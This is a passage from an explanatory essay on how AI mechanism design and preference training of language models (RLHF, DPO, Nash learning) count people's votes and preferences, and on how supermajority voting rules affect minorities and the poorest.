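The closest follow-up, *HCMD-zero*, dropped the fixed voting formula and instead trained its simulated voters on real votes, using every player's endowments, contributions and payouts. The AI also competed against copies of itself rather than a standard rule. After seven cycles of data collection and retraining, its rule resembled the original and won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This makes it less likely that the original result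 depended on one formula. The rule also became harsher towards rich players who contributed nothing. In one condition, their share of the fund fell from about 17% after the fourth cycle to 6% after the seventh. But the endowments followed the same pattern as before, so the only possible minority was again the richest player. *HCMD-zero* lists "dictatorship of the majority" as a limitation.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, came closer to the missing case. They tested an AI on 236 groups whose players had endowments of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so each group had a single poorest player. However, they trained this AI to maximise total earnings, and nobody voted. Moving a coin from one player to another doesn't change the total, so the AI's score depended on how much people contributed, and not directly on how the poorest fared. The AI produced higher total earnings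 than the standard rules, but it could have done so while treating the poorest player well or badly.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) also replaced votes with total earnings. In its game, an AI gave players resources from a common pool, and they decided how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%. A player who received nothing had nothing to return, and so could not put pressure on anyone.

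One rule paid people in proportion to their last contribution, so a player who returned nothing once was shut out for good. No group under this rule still had all four players active at the end. The AI usually shut people out for only one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Total earnings under the AI were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient (here on a scale from 0 to 1) was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. An objective can therefore protect people who currently have no power, if they will contribute when given another chance. It would do less for someone who could never return anything, because supporting that person would drain the pool.

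The researchers wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI, sharing the pool almost equally when it was nearly full and rewarding contributors when it was low. Players clearly favoured this rule over a retrained AI that produced higher but less equal total earnings. This suggests that training for approval can lead to more equality than maximising total earnings. But the players had read a clear explanation of the simple rule and only a statement of the AI's goal, which could account for some of their preference.

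Other researchers have used AI to design taxes, though mostly with simulated people. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the best-known attempt, the AI Economist, which was designed to achieve a high product of equality and total income. It set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. The simulated government returned the revenue in equal payments, so the poorest could still have gained overall. But Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that real voters would accept such a tax schedule, and cite it as an example of what can go wrong when simulated people don't behave like real ones.

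Recent simulations have added elections. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play the citizens and choose a new tax planner each year by majority vote, after reading the candidates' proposed tax schedules. The outcomes ranged from a majority exploiting everyone else to changes of leader that raised overall welfare. The models were not told to exploit anyone, but they may have picked up ideas about politics from their training text, so this is weak evidence about how people would vote. *PoliticalSim* (2026) has seven parties, voters who know what taxes they have paid and transfers they have received, and interest groups that offer contributions to legislators. A simulation like this could help separate the effect of majority voting from the effect of money in politics.

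### Criticism of the method

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI". They regard the work as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy needs leadership, organised groups and public debate as well as voting. An AI that adds up votes takes people's preferences as given, although people may change their minds when they hear each other's reasons.

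The missing features matter for minorities, even if part of this dispute is about a label. An outvoted group in a real democracy can organise, look for allies and try to persuade the majority. The players in the investment game could only contribute or hold back, which is why the ability to withdraw mattered so much. Some of the original researchers now largely accept the criticism. Tacchetti and colleagues write that simple majority rule risks disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views, and that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy. They hope that language models will help people deliberate as well as vote.

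They also point out that participants who know an AI is learning from them might behave strategically to influence it. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a related problem in a method for teaching driverless cars to make ethical choices. The method represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of a case, such as how many people are at risk, and averages the lists. When two groups disagree with each other but the members of each group agree among themselves, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, even if everyone is honest.

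A simple case shows why. Suppose there are only two features, so that each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow on a page, and that disputes are spread evenly over the angle between the two arrows. If the minority is 30% of the population and the arrows are at right angles, the average of everyone's weights points 23 degrees away from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26%. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the minority wins only about 13%. The minority therefore loses a larger share of disputes when its weights differ more from the majority's.

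Strategic answers make this worse, because each group can exaggerate its weights to pull the average towards its own position, and the larger group can pull harder. Feffer and colleagues found that there isn't always a stable outcome in which each group sticks to one definite answer, but whenever there is, the majority wins every dispute.

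## How preference training of language models counts opinions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has to turn many people's judgements into one way of behaving, so it is in effect a voting rule. It is a rather odd one because strong feelings can affect the result, but only if people's choices are noisy, and because the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers people saw.

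### From comparisons to one trained model

The reward model that developers fit to people's pairwise comparisons gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, puts the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The modelled probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, and it follows the same logistic curve that Koster and colleagues used for their simulated voters. Developers choose the scores that make the observed choices as likely as possible. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

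The formula has one set of scores for everybody. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging. If 60 people out of 100 always prefer A and the other 40 always prefer B, the fitted model is the same as if all 100 people each chose A 60% of the time. In both cases, A's score is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

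How often the trained model gives the minority's answer then depends on the penalty. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) sets out the standard solution, in which the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gave A and B equally often. With λ = 1, it gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. With λ = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, so B nearly disappears even though the rewards still reflect how many raters preferred it.

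### Why the scores follow the Borda count

When there are only two answers, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are three or more, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over all its possible rivals. The name comes from a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

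If every pair of answers is equally common in the data, an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, because if an answer won more often than the formula predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice, for example when 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

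| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. This is better for the 40 people, who would get their least favourite answer under majority rule. However, B wins only if C is in the data. If raters see only A and B, A wins 60% to 40%.

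Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is an average of percentiles. Each person in effect reports the share of possible answers they like less than this one, which must lie between 0 and 1 however much they care. A student who urgently needs a piece of information therefore has no more influence than one who finds it mildly interesting, if both rank it first. This also limits the influence of fanatics, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

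### When strength of feeling counts

These percentiles assume that people always pick the answer they like better. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead assume that each person chooses with some randomness, and that the randomness matters less when more is at stake. Someone who gets utility u(A) from one answer and u(B) from the other, both between 0 and 1, picks A with probability

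1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

where β measures how reliably choices follow utility. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but now each person has their own utilities.

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A, valuing it at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 1 and A at 0. The average utility of B is 0.70, compared with 0.36 for A.

| β | Chance that someone in the 60% picks A | Chance that someone in the 40% picks B | Comparisons won by B |
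|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 58% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 62% |
| 16 | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 100% | 40% |

At β = 5, people who slightly prefer A often pick B by accident, while people who need B rarely pick A. B therefore wins about 62% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although most people prefer A. At β = 50, there is almost no noise, and A wins about 60% of comparisons. The higher score switches from B to A at a β of about 16.

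RLHF is therefore not simply majority rule, because noise lets the intensity of preferences count, as it did for the expected vote share. Relying on this to protect minorities would be unwise. Clearer instructions or more careful raters would reduce the noise, which most developers would regard as an improvement, but this could turn the result against the minority. Noise also lets intensity count only if raters make fewer errors when they have more at stake. If everyone picks the wrong answer 20% of the time through inattention, regardless of the stakes, A still wins 56% of comparisons.

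### Nash learning: a lottery instead of a score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the single score with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second. The method then looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats by majority. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because two players competing to produce the answer people prefer would each choose it. Such a lottery always exists, even when every answer loses to some other answer.

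Their main example has three answers, X, Y and Z. Suppose 32% of people prefer Y to X, 34% prefer X to Z and 34% prefer Z to Y, and that everyone is indifferent between the other pairs. The preferences then form a cycle, in which Y beats X, X beats Z and Z beats Y. X has the highest Borda count by a small margin, so RLHF with a weak penalty gives X nearly every time. If the 32% became 35% and the other groups shrank equally, RLHF would switch to Y. The Nash lottery gives X and Y 34% of the time each and Z 32% of the time, and these probabilities change little when the groups change size. Munos and colleagues consider the lottery better suited to a population with diverse preferences.

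That is true when majorities form a circle, but otherwise Nash learning can be worse for a minority than RLHF. If one answer beats every other by majority, the Nash lottery gives that answer every time. In the example with 60 people who rank A, B, C and 40 who rank B, C, A, Nash learning picks A, which the 40 rank last, while RLHF picks B. With only two answers, both methods favour whichever wins more comparisons, so in the table above Nash learning also switches from B to A as the noise falls.

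### Distortion: how much average utility the counting loses

Gölz and colleagues ask how far these methods can fall short of the highest average utility. They define a method's distortion as the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half of what was possible. In the 60/40 example, the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9, when A wins, and 1 when B wins.

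If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning achieves exactly this. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number, and at least about β when β is large.

| β | Nash learning (best possible guarantee) | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
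|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 625 |

Distortion grows as people's choices become more reliable, because a person who always picks the better answer doesn't reveal how much better it is.

The proof that no method can do better uses an example in which a small minority has a great deal at stake. Take β = 5 and suppose that 11% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.05 from any other. The minority nearly always picks the special answer when it appears, while the majority leans only slightly against it, so the two effects cancel. Every comparison is a 50:50 split, and the special answer cannot be identified from the data. Its average utility is about 0.11, compared with 0.04 for each of the others. If there are many answers, any method will almost certainly choose one of the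 others, and the minority will get nothing. Poor people who need advice about a benefit that nobody else can claim could be in roughly this position.

RLHF can do far worse when there is a limit on how far the trained model may move from the original. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their construction, with numbers added here, has a popular answer, a passable one and a niche one. For 96% of people, the popular answer is worth 1, the passable one 0.2 and the niche one nothing. The other 4% value only the niche answer, at 1. With β = 5, the passable answer beats the niche one about 70% of the time. But if nearly all comparisons in the data are against the popular answer, the niche answer gets a higher score than the passable one, because it wins 4.6% of those comparisons and the passable one wins 3.7%. If the original model almost never gives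 the popular answer and the trained model must stay close to it, training pushes the model towards the niche answer. This benefits the 4% at the expense of the 96%, so errors in counting don't always favour the majority.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that this failure comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. They study a version of RLHF that caps the scores. When the comparisons use the original model's own answers, the distortion of this capped version grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so this is more a refinement than a rebuttal. A fairly practical way for developers to avoid the worst results is therefore to collect comparisons of answers like those the model produces.

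### Good averages and badly served groups

A method with low distortion can still leave a minority with nothing, because distortion is based on averages. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee does not extend to subgroups. They propose a method that uses information about which groups a user belongs to and can give different groups different lotteries. They aim to match the best possible guarantee for every group at once, even when groups overlap.

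The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, trained on those, and used other people's ratings to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups. One group was everybody, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a separate test, a language model playing sixteen characters rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

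| Method | Coffee ratings by people | Ratings by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The new method without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| No training: all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| The new method with group information | 1.08 | 1.07 |

A figure of 1.28 means that the worst-served group could have had 28% more utility from the lottery that suited it best. For that group, training on everyone's preferences was worse than handing out coffee at random. With the answers about the sky, two of which were factually wrong, training was better for the worst-served group than random choice. Random choice often gave an answer that hardly anybody wanted, and training removed it. This suggests that pooled training helps even atypical groups when people agree on what is bad, and hurts them when the choice is a matter of taste.

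The researchers chose some of the groups because their preferences were unusual, so we can't infer from the figures how a typical group would fare. The remedy also works only where different people can be given different things, as when a chatbot answers two users differently. A country can't easily give two residents different tax systems. The remedy requires someone to decide which groups count and to know who belongs to them.

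### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited data from anonymous raters who choose without noise cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average utility. In the 60/40 example, the comparisons would split 60 to 40 whether the minority cared enormously about B or hardly at all.

Asking the same person more than once helps a little, because it helps distinguish disagreement between people from indecision. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons. If 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, two choices by the same person always agree. If everybody is undecided and picks A 60% of the time, two choices by the same person agree only 52% of the time. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another by the same person is enough for an approximate correction to the training. Learning the best policy exactly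 requires far more, and their method for this uses only the data on which all types of people agree, so it discards most of the data when the population is diverse.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also ranks answers by their Borda count, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In one paper's example, one third of people strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO ranks it first, although its average utility is the lowest of the three. Two thirds of people would give up a great deal to satisfy the mild preference of the other third.

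The outcome can also depend on how often developers include each answer. In another example, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. Shirali and colleagues found similar effects in opinion polls. They used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, with four options from very likely to not at all likely. From the replies, they estimated the preferences of Republicans, Democrats and people who were neither. The Borda count ranked the third option first, although each group ranked it second or third, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A modest change in how often each option appeared changed the Borda winner. Choosing a survey reply is an artificial task, so this is better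 evidence that real opinions can produce the instability than that it is common in chatbots.

Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average because the scale of anyone's utility is partly arbitrary. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities would not change their choices or which answer has the highest average, but it could change who counts as worst off. By their reasoning, comparisons alone cannot support an objective such as MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-served group. The objection has less force when an AI is dividing money, because who is poorest can be seen from incomes rather than inferred from choices.

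### When raters vote strategically

The Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the earlier example, 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, and B wins with a count of 70%. If the 60 pretend to like C better than B, B's count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. The minority can respond by pretending to like C best. C then wins with 70%, which the 40 still prefer to a win for A. But the majority can prevent this if half of its members rank B second and the other half rank C second. Neither B nor C can then get more than 55%, however the minority votes, so A wins. A well-organised majority can therefore cancel the minority's advantage under the Borda count.

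Feffer and colleagues found something similar when they averaged people's moral preferences for driverless cars. Whenever the strategic contest reaches a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. They add that the members of a group don't need to conspire, as long as each knows the sizes of the groups and the current average. The contest has no stable outcome when the two groups are close to equal in size and almost completely opposed.

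They also consider two replacements for the average. Taking the median of each feature's weight removes an individual's reason to lie, but then the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% wins 30% of disputes on average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also uses random dictatorship as its central example of a rule for AI training that cannot be manipulated.

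Critics of random dictatorship usually complain that it leaves too much to chance. This objection seems strong for a single momentous decision, but it is weaker for a chatbot that answers the same question a million times, since a group with 30% of the population would get its preferred answer about 300,000 times. However, a 1% group that wanted something dangerous would also get its preferred answer about 10,000 times.

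Paid raters rarely have much reason to misreport their preferences, because they may never use the product. Users who rate a chatbot's answers to political questions have more reason to misreport, and they can also organise to do so.

### Who votes, what is on the ballot, and how the votes count

A reward model can neglect a minority because too few of its members took part, or because of how the training combined their judgements with everyone else's, and the two causes are easy to confuse. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but does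 much more harm to the poorer ones, who rely on the information to work out whether they can afford college.

The company could recruit more low-income students. If most college applicants were low-income but few of the company's customers were, a representative sample would solve the problem. If 20% of applicants were low-income, the others in a representative sample would still outvote them four to one, and the company would need to count differently, for example by asking how much the information matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) likewise warns that a reward model may fail to reflect the diversity of its raters even when they are representative. Its title refers to different reasons for consulting raters. Fair representation matters in itself if raters are consulted because they have authority over how the AI should behave, but if they only supply evidence, a few well-informed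 people might be enough.

Experiments have found that a model's behavior depends on both who rates its answers and how training handles their disagreements. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared models trained on ratings from different demographic groups, such as liberals and conservatives, and found that they behaved differently. It then varied how training handled disagreement while keeping the raters the same. Using every rating reduced the model's toxicity score by 0.242 and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, while majority voting reduced it less. People who object to an answer may have noticed something that most raters missed, and a majority vote discards their objections. Even a developer who cares only about quality therefore has a reason to count minority opinions.

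A language model may not reflect a group's views even if that group is the largest. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that models' judgements were furthest from those of the largest demographic group among the annotators, which had 169 members. A language model is trained on a great deal of text before anyone rates its answers, so it may already suit some groups better than others.

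Preference training also depends on which answers people are given to compare. If both answers in every comparison reflect the same outlook, people who don't share it can only pick the one they dislike less, and their choices won't reveal what they wanted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that certain preferences cannot be learned from comparisons collected in standard ways, and introduces a dataset designed to capture more of them. Whoever generates the answers has power over the result, like the agenda setter in a legislature, even if the votes are counted fairly.

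### What the measurements show

In theory, pooling hides disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored a harmful answer higher for 4% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The figure was 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons. It was 25% for a model trained on both sets, because the single score had to trade one aim against the other.

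They then trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The ranges were wider for the pooled data, so developers can detect disagreement without knowing who the raters were. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range penalises anything that some raters would strongly dislike. This cut the figure to 13% for their best model, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The two groups of raters were following different instructions rather than their own values, but the technique could still flag answers that a minority finds unacceptable.

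Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to measure the harm to minorities directly. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. One group preferred short answers, another detailed ones, and the third technical, formal ones. A reward model trained on all the comparisons matched one group's choices 56.2% of the time, and the others' 41.2% and 40.3%. Training separate reward models on clusters of similar comparisons raised these figures to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%.

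The paper calls the best-served group the majority and the other two groups minorities, and concludes that pooling lets majorities dominate. But each group had 20 raters, who made roughly the same number of comparisons each, so there was no majority, and size cannot explain why one group was served best. The pooled model also agreed with the raters only 46.9% of the time overall, worse than a coin toss, so it had learned almost nothing useful about anyone. If a quarter of the comparisons were in the test set, as the split of raters implies, each group's figure rests on about 80 of them, and much of the gap between the groups could be due to chance. The experiment does show that one score cannot serve people who want incompatible things, but it would have to vary the size of the groups to show that size matters.

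People whose preferred answer loses a comparison may not be much worse off if they also like the winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and regions which answers were acceptable, not which was best. Three people rated three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more raters, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that a majority accepted. For example, Malaysians may date their country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

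Chua and colleagues read this as a sign that majority counting suppresses valid cultural perspectives. The headline figure is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because raters accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The raters' written reasons are better evidence, since some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local points of view. The raters' leniency can also help minorities, because where people find several answers acceptable, a developer can look for one that hardly anyone rejects. Systems such as the Habermas Machine try to do this for groups with opposing views.

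On some questions, there may be no answer that people agree on. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values each came up in fewer than a quarter of responses. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, deferring to experts or including unpopular views. People also disagreed about safety restrictions and about how human an AI should seem.

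These were short replies from English-speaking online workers, and someone who didn't mention a value may still have wanted it. Two people who classified the same replies agreed only moderately. But if the pattern is roughly right, almost everyone is in a minority about something, which would be much less worrying than one group losing every time. The study did not report whether the same people hold the unpopular view across topics. It did find that many people distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. A pairwise comparison can't record that distinction, although acting on it would often let a majority have its preferred default without depriving anyone else.

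## Supermajorities, vetoes and approval from every group

A chatbot can give different people different answers, but people who share a tax system have to choose a single policy. A long-standing way to protect people who might be outvoted is to require more than a simple majority for any change. But this mostly helps people who are content with things as they are, and the poorest often aren't. Another approach is to look for proposals with support in every group, including small ones.

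### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for higher thresholds in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes a hypothetical person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side they will be on in later votes. This person expects two kinds of cost.

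The harm people suffer from being outvoted falls as the number who must agree rises, and reaches zero under unanimity, when anyone can block anything. But reaching a decision also becomes harder, and the difficulty rises very steeply near unanimity. A group that needs everybody's agreement can't replace a member who asks for too much, as it could at a lower threshold, so each person can hold out for most of the gains.

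The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost from being outvoted and from bargaining. Suppose a resident expects to lose $300 a year from being outvoted under simple majority, $150 under a two-thirds rule and nothing under unanimity. If the resident expects bargaining under those rules to cost $50, $100 and $2,000, the totals are $350, $250 and $2,000, so the resident should choose the two-thirds rule.

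Buchanan and Tullock conclude that different decisions need different thresholds. A vote that could take away someone's property should need close to unanimous support, as when a town asks nearly all the neighbours to approve a new use for a plot of land, but decisions about most public services can pass with less. They see little reason to prefer a simple majority of 51% to a threshold of 49%.

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning is less useful to the poorest because it assumes that people can't predict which side of a vote they will be on. They accept that it has little relevance to a society divided into predictable class, racial or religious coalitions, one of which already has the advantage. They think some movement between groups is enough to avoid this problem, but a persistent minority can by definition predict its losses. They also observe that people need less protection from a majority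 when laws apply to everyone alike. A linear tax that pays for an equal transfer is such a law, so by their argument it could reasonably require a smaller majority than a tax whose proceeds the majority can keep.

The following chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that giving everyone a veto need not prevent worthwhile changes, because the winners can compensate the losers. If smoke from a factory does enough damage to nearby homes, the homeowners can pay the factory to install cleaner equipment and both sides gain. The victims pay the polluter here because the factory is already polluting and can veto any change. But a transfer from rich to poor creates no surplus to compensate the rich, so a selfish rich person would veto it. Selfish people could agree to such a transfer only before they knew who would be rich, as a form of insurance.

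### Which mistake costs more

The political scientist Douglas Rae also imagined a chooser who doesn't know how they will vote, but reached a different conclusion. Rae's chooser wants the lowest chance of ending up on the losing side, that is, of opposing a proposal that passes or supporting one that fails. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority is the only rule that minimizes this chance.

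Five people who each have an even chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, illustrate the result.

| Votes needed to pass | Chance of opposing a proposal that passes | Chance of supporting one that fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| 5 | 0% | 47% | 47% |

The disagreement with Buchanan and Tullock is largely about whether it is worse to live under an unwanted policy or to miss a wanted one. If they are equally bad, three votes is the best threshold. If living under an unwanted policy is more than 1.5 times as bad, four votes is better, and if it is more than four times as bad, everyone should have a veto.

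Someone with a secure income and a house might well see unwanted changes as the greater danger, while someone who depends on help that doesn't exist yet would probably worry more about missing a good policy. If missing a good policy is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad for the second person as living under an unwanted one, a threshold of two votes out of five would serve them best in the example. If it is more than four times as bad, a single vote should be enough. Such low thresholds are hardly practical, because two contradictory proposals could both pass, but the calculation shows that caution doesn't always favour a higher threshold.

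Rae's standard counts how often people lose, but not how much. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, instead compare rules by how well off people can expect to be. They find that majority rule is often the best of the rules that treat voters alike and give them no reason to lie. But when preferences are correlated, another such rule is sometimes better for everybody. Their model still gives all voters the same prospects before the vote. A persistent minority has worse prospects from the start, so neither result shows that majority rule is best for such a group.

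### Preventing cycles

A higher threshold can also stop a group from voting in circles. When options differ in several ways, there is often another option that a simple majority prefers to the current one. Caplin and Nalebuff proved that, under certain conditions on how voters' preferences are spread, no alternative can get 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite.

Suppose, for example, that voters' favourite options are spread evenly over a triangle, and everyone votes for the closer of two options. The supporters of any challenger to the mean all lie on one side of a straight line through the mean. At most 5/9 of the triangle, or about 56%, lies on one side of any such line. This maximum rises as options differ in more ways, but for evenly spread voters it never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If a change requires 64% of the vote, then no option can replace the mean.

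This works only if enough voters have fairly moderate views. When three equal groups divide $90 and each cares only about its own share, any two have 67% of the votes and can still take everything from the third. In a larger electorate, a proposal to take money from one person and share it among all the others would pass under any rule short of unanimity. Higher thresholds are therefore least reliable in disputes over who gets the money, where a small, poor group has the most to fear.

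### Protecting the status quo

Some political scientists deny that supermajority rules protect minorities in general. If a change needs two thirds of the vote, the status quo stays even when 60% of voters want the change. This protects a minority that likes the status quo, at the expense of any minority that wants to change it.

Raising the threshold slightly can take away a small group's influence. Suppose a council has three rich members, three on middle incomes and two poor ones, and each group votes together.

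| Votes needed | Which groups can pass a proposal |
|---|---|
| 5 | Any two groups |
| 6 | The rich and the middle, or all three |
| 7 | Only all three together |

When a proposal needs five votes, the poor are as useful to a partner as any other group. When it needs six, the rich and the middle can pass it together, but neither can pass it with only the poor, so the votes of the poor are never necessary. When it needs seven, every group has a veto, so the poor can block a cut to an existing benefit but cannot get a new one without the consent of the rich.

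Critics of supermajorities argue that a minority's best protection is its ability to overturn a bad outcome by finding new allies. A higher threshold makes this harder, so the worst outcome a group could be stuck with gets no better and may get worse. A minority may also block a change it would welcome because it expects further changes that it wouldn't, as Laing and Slotznick showed in a 1987 laboratory experiment. In the United States, senators repeatedly obstructed civil rights laws with the filibuster, which is in practice a supermajority requirement.

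A law's effects can also change while the law stays the same. A benefit fixed at $500 a month loses half its value when prices double, even if nobody votes to cut it. Under a high voting threshold, a minority that had been satisfied with the benefit might be unable to restore its value.

The argument for simple majority is persuasive when coalitions change, but weaker when the same majority stays together on every issue, because the outvoted group then can't find allies. A veto may then be the only protection available through voting, although constitutional rights could also help. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes supermajority rules for legislation, which protect minorities' interests but arguably not their rights, from a bill of rights, which protects individuals.

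### A two-thirds rule for redistribution

The worked example of the Meltzer–Richard model shows how this could affect the poorest. In it, a linear tax pays for an equal transfer, and the logarithm of income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7. The mean income is at about the 64th percentile, so at most 64% of people can gain from any tax.

If a change needs two thirds of the votes, a tax increase needs the support of the person at the 67th percentile of income, who earns about 6% more than the mean and doesn't want any tax. A society that starts with no tax therefore continues to have none, even though nearly two thirds of the population would like some redistribution.

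The same rule makes taxes harder to cut. A cut has to win over the person at the 33rd percentile, who earns 58% of the mean and would like a tax of about 30%. Any rate between zero and 30% therefore stays once it is in place. For each threshold, the table gives the range of tax rates that nobody can change and the transfer at each end of that range, as a share of what mean income would be without tax.

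| Votes needed for a change | Lowest tax that can last | Highest tax that can last | Transfer at the lowest | Transfer at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 18% | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 55% | 13% | 22% | 0.111 | 0.172 |
| 60% | 6% | 26% | 0.058 | 0.191 |
| Two thirds | 0% | 30% | 0 | 0.208 |
| 90% | 0% | 41% | 0 | 0.241 |

A person who earns nothing would prefer the two-thirds rule to simple majority if the tax were already 30%, but not if there were no tax. The higher threshold only widens the range of possible outcomes, and where a country ends up in that range depends on its history. A supermajority rule could therefore entrench either a generous welfare state or the lack of one.

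The complete block on new taxes also depends on how unequal incomes are. If the standard deviation were 1, the mean would be at the 69th percentile, and two thirds of voters would support a small tax. The person at the 67th percentile would favour a rate of about 6%.

### The status quo in AI training

When a legislature rejects a bill, the existing law continues, but the default is less obvious when people reject a change to an AI system. Developers might keep the behaviour the model learned from its training text, keep the version currently in use, or have the model decline to answer.

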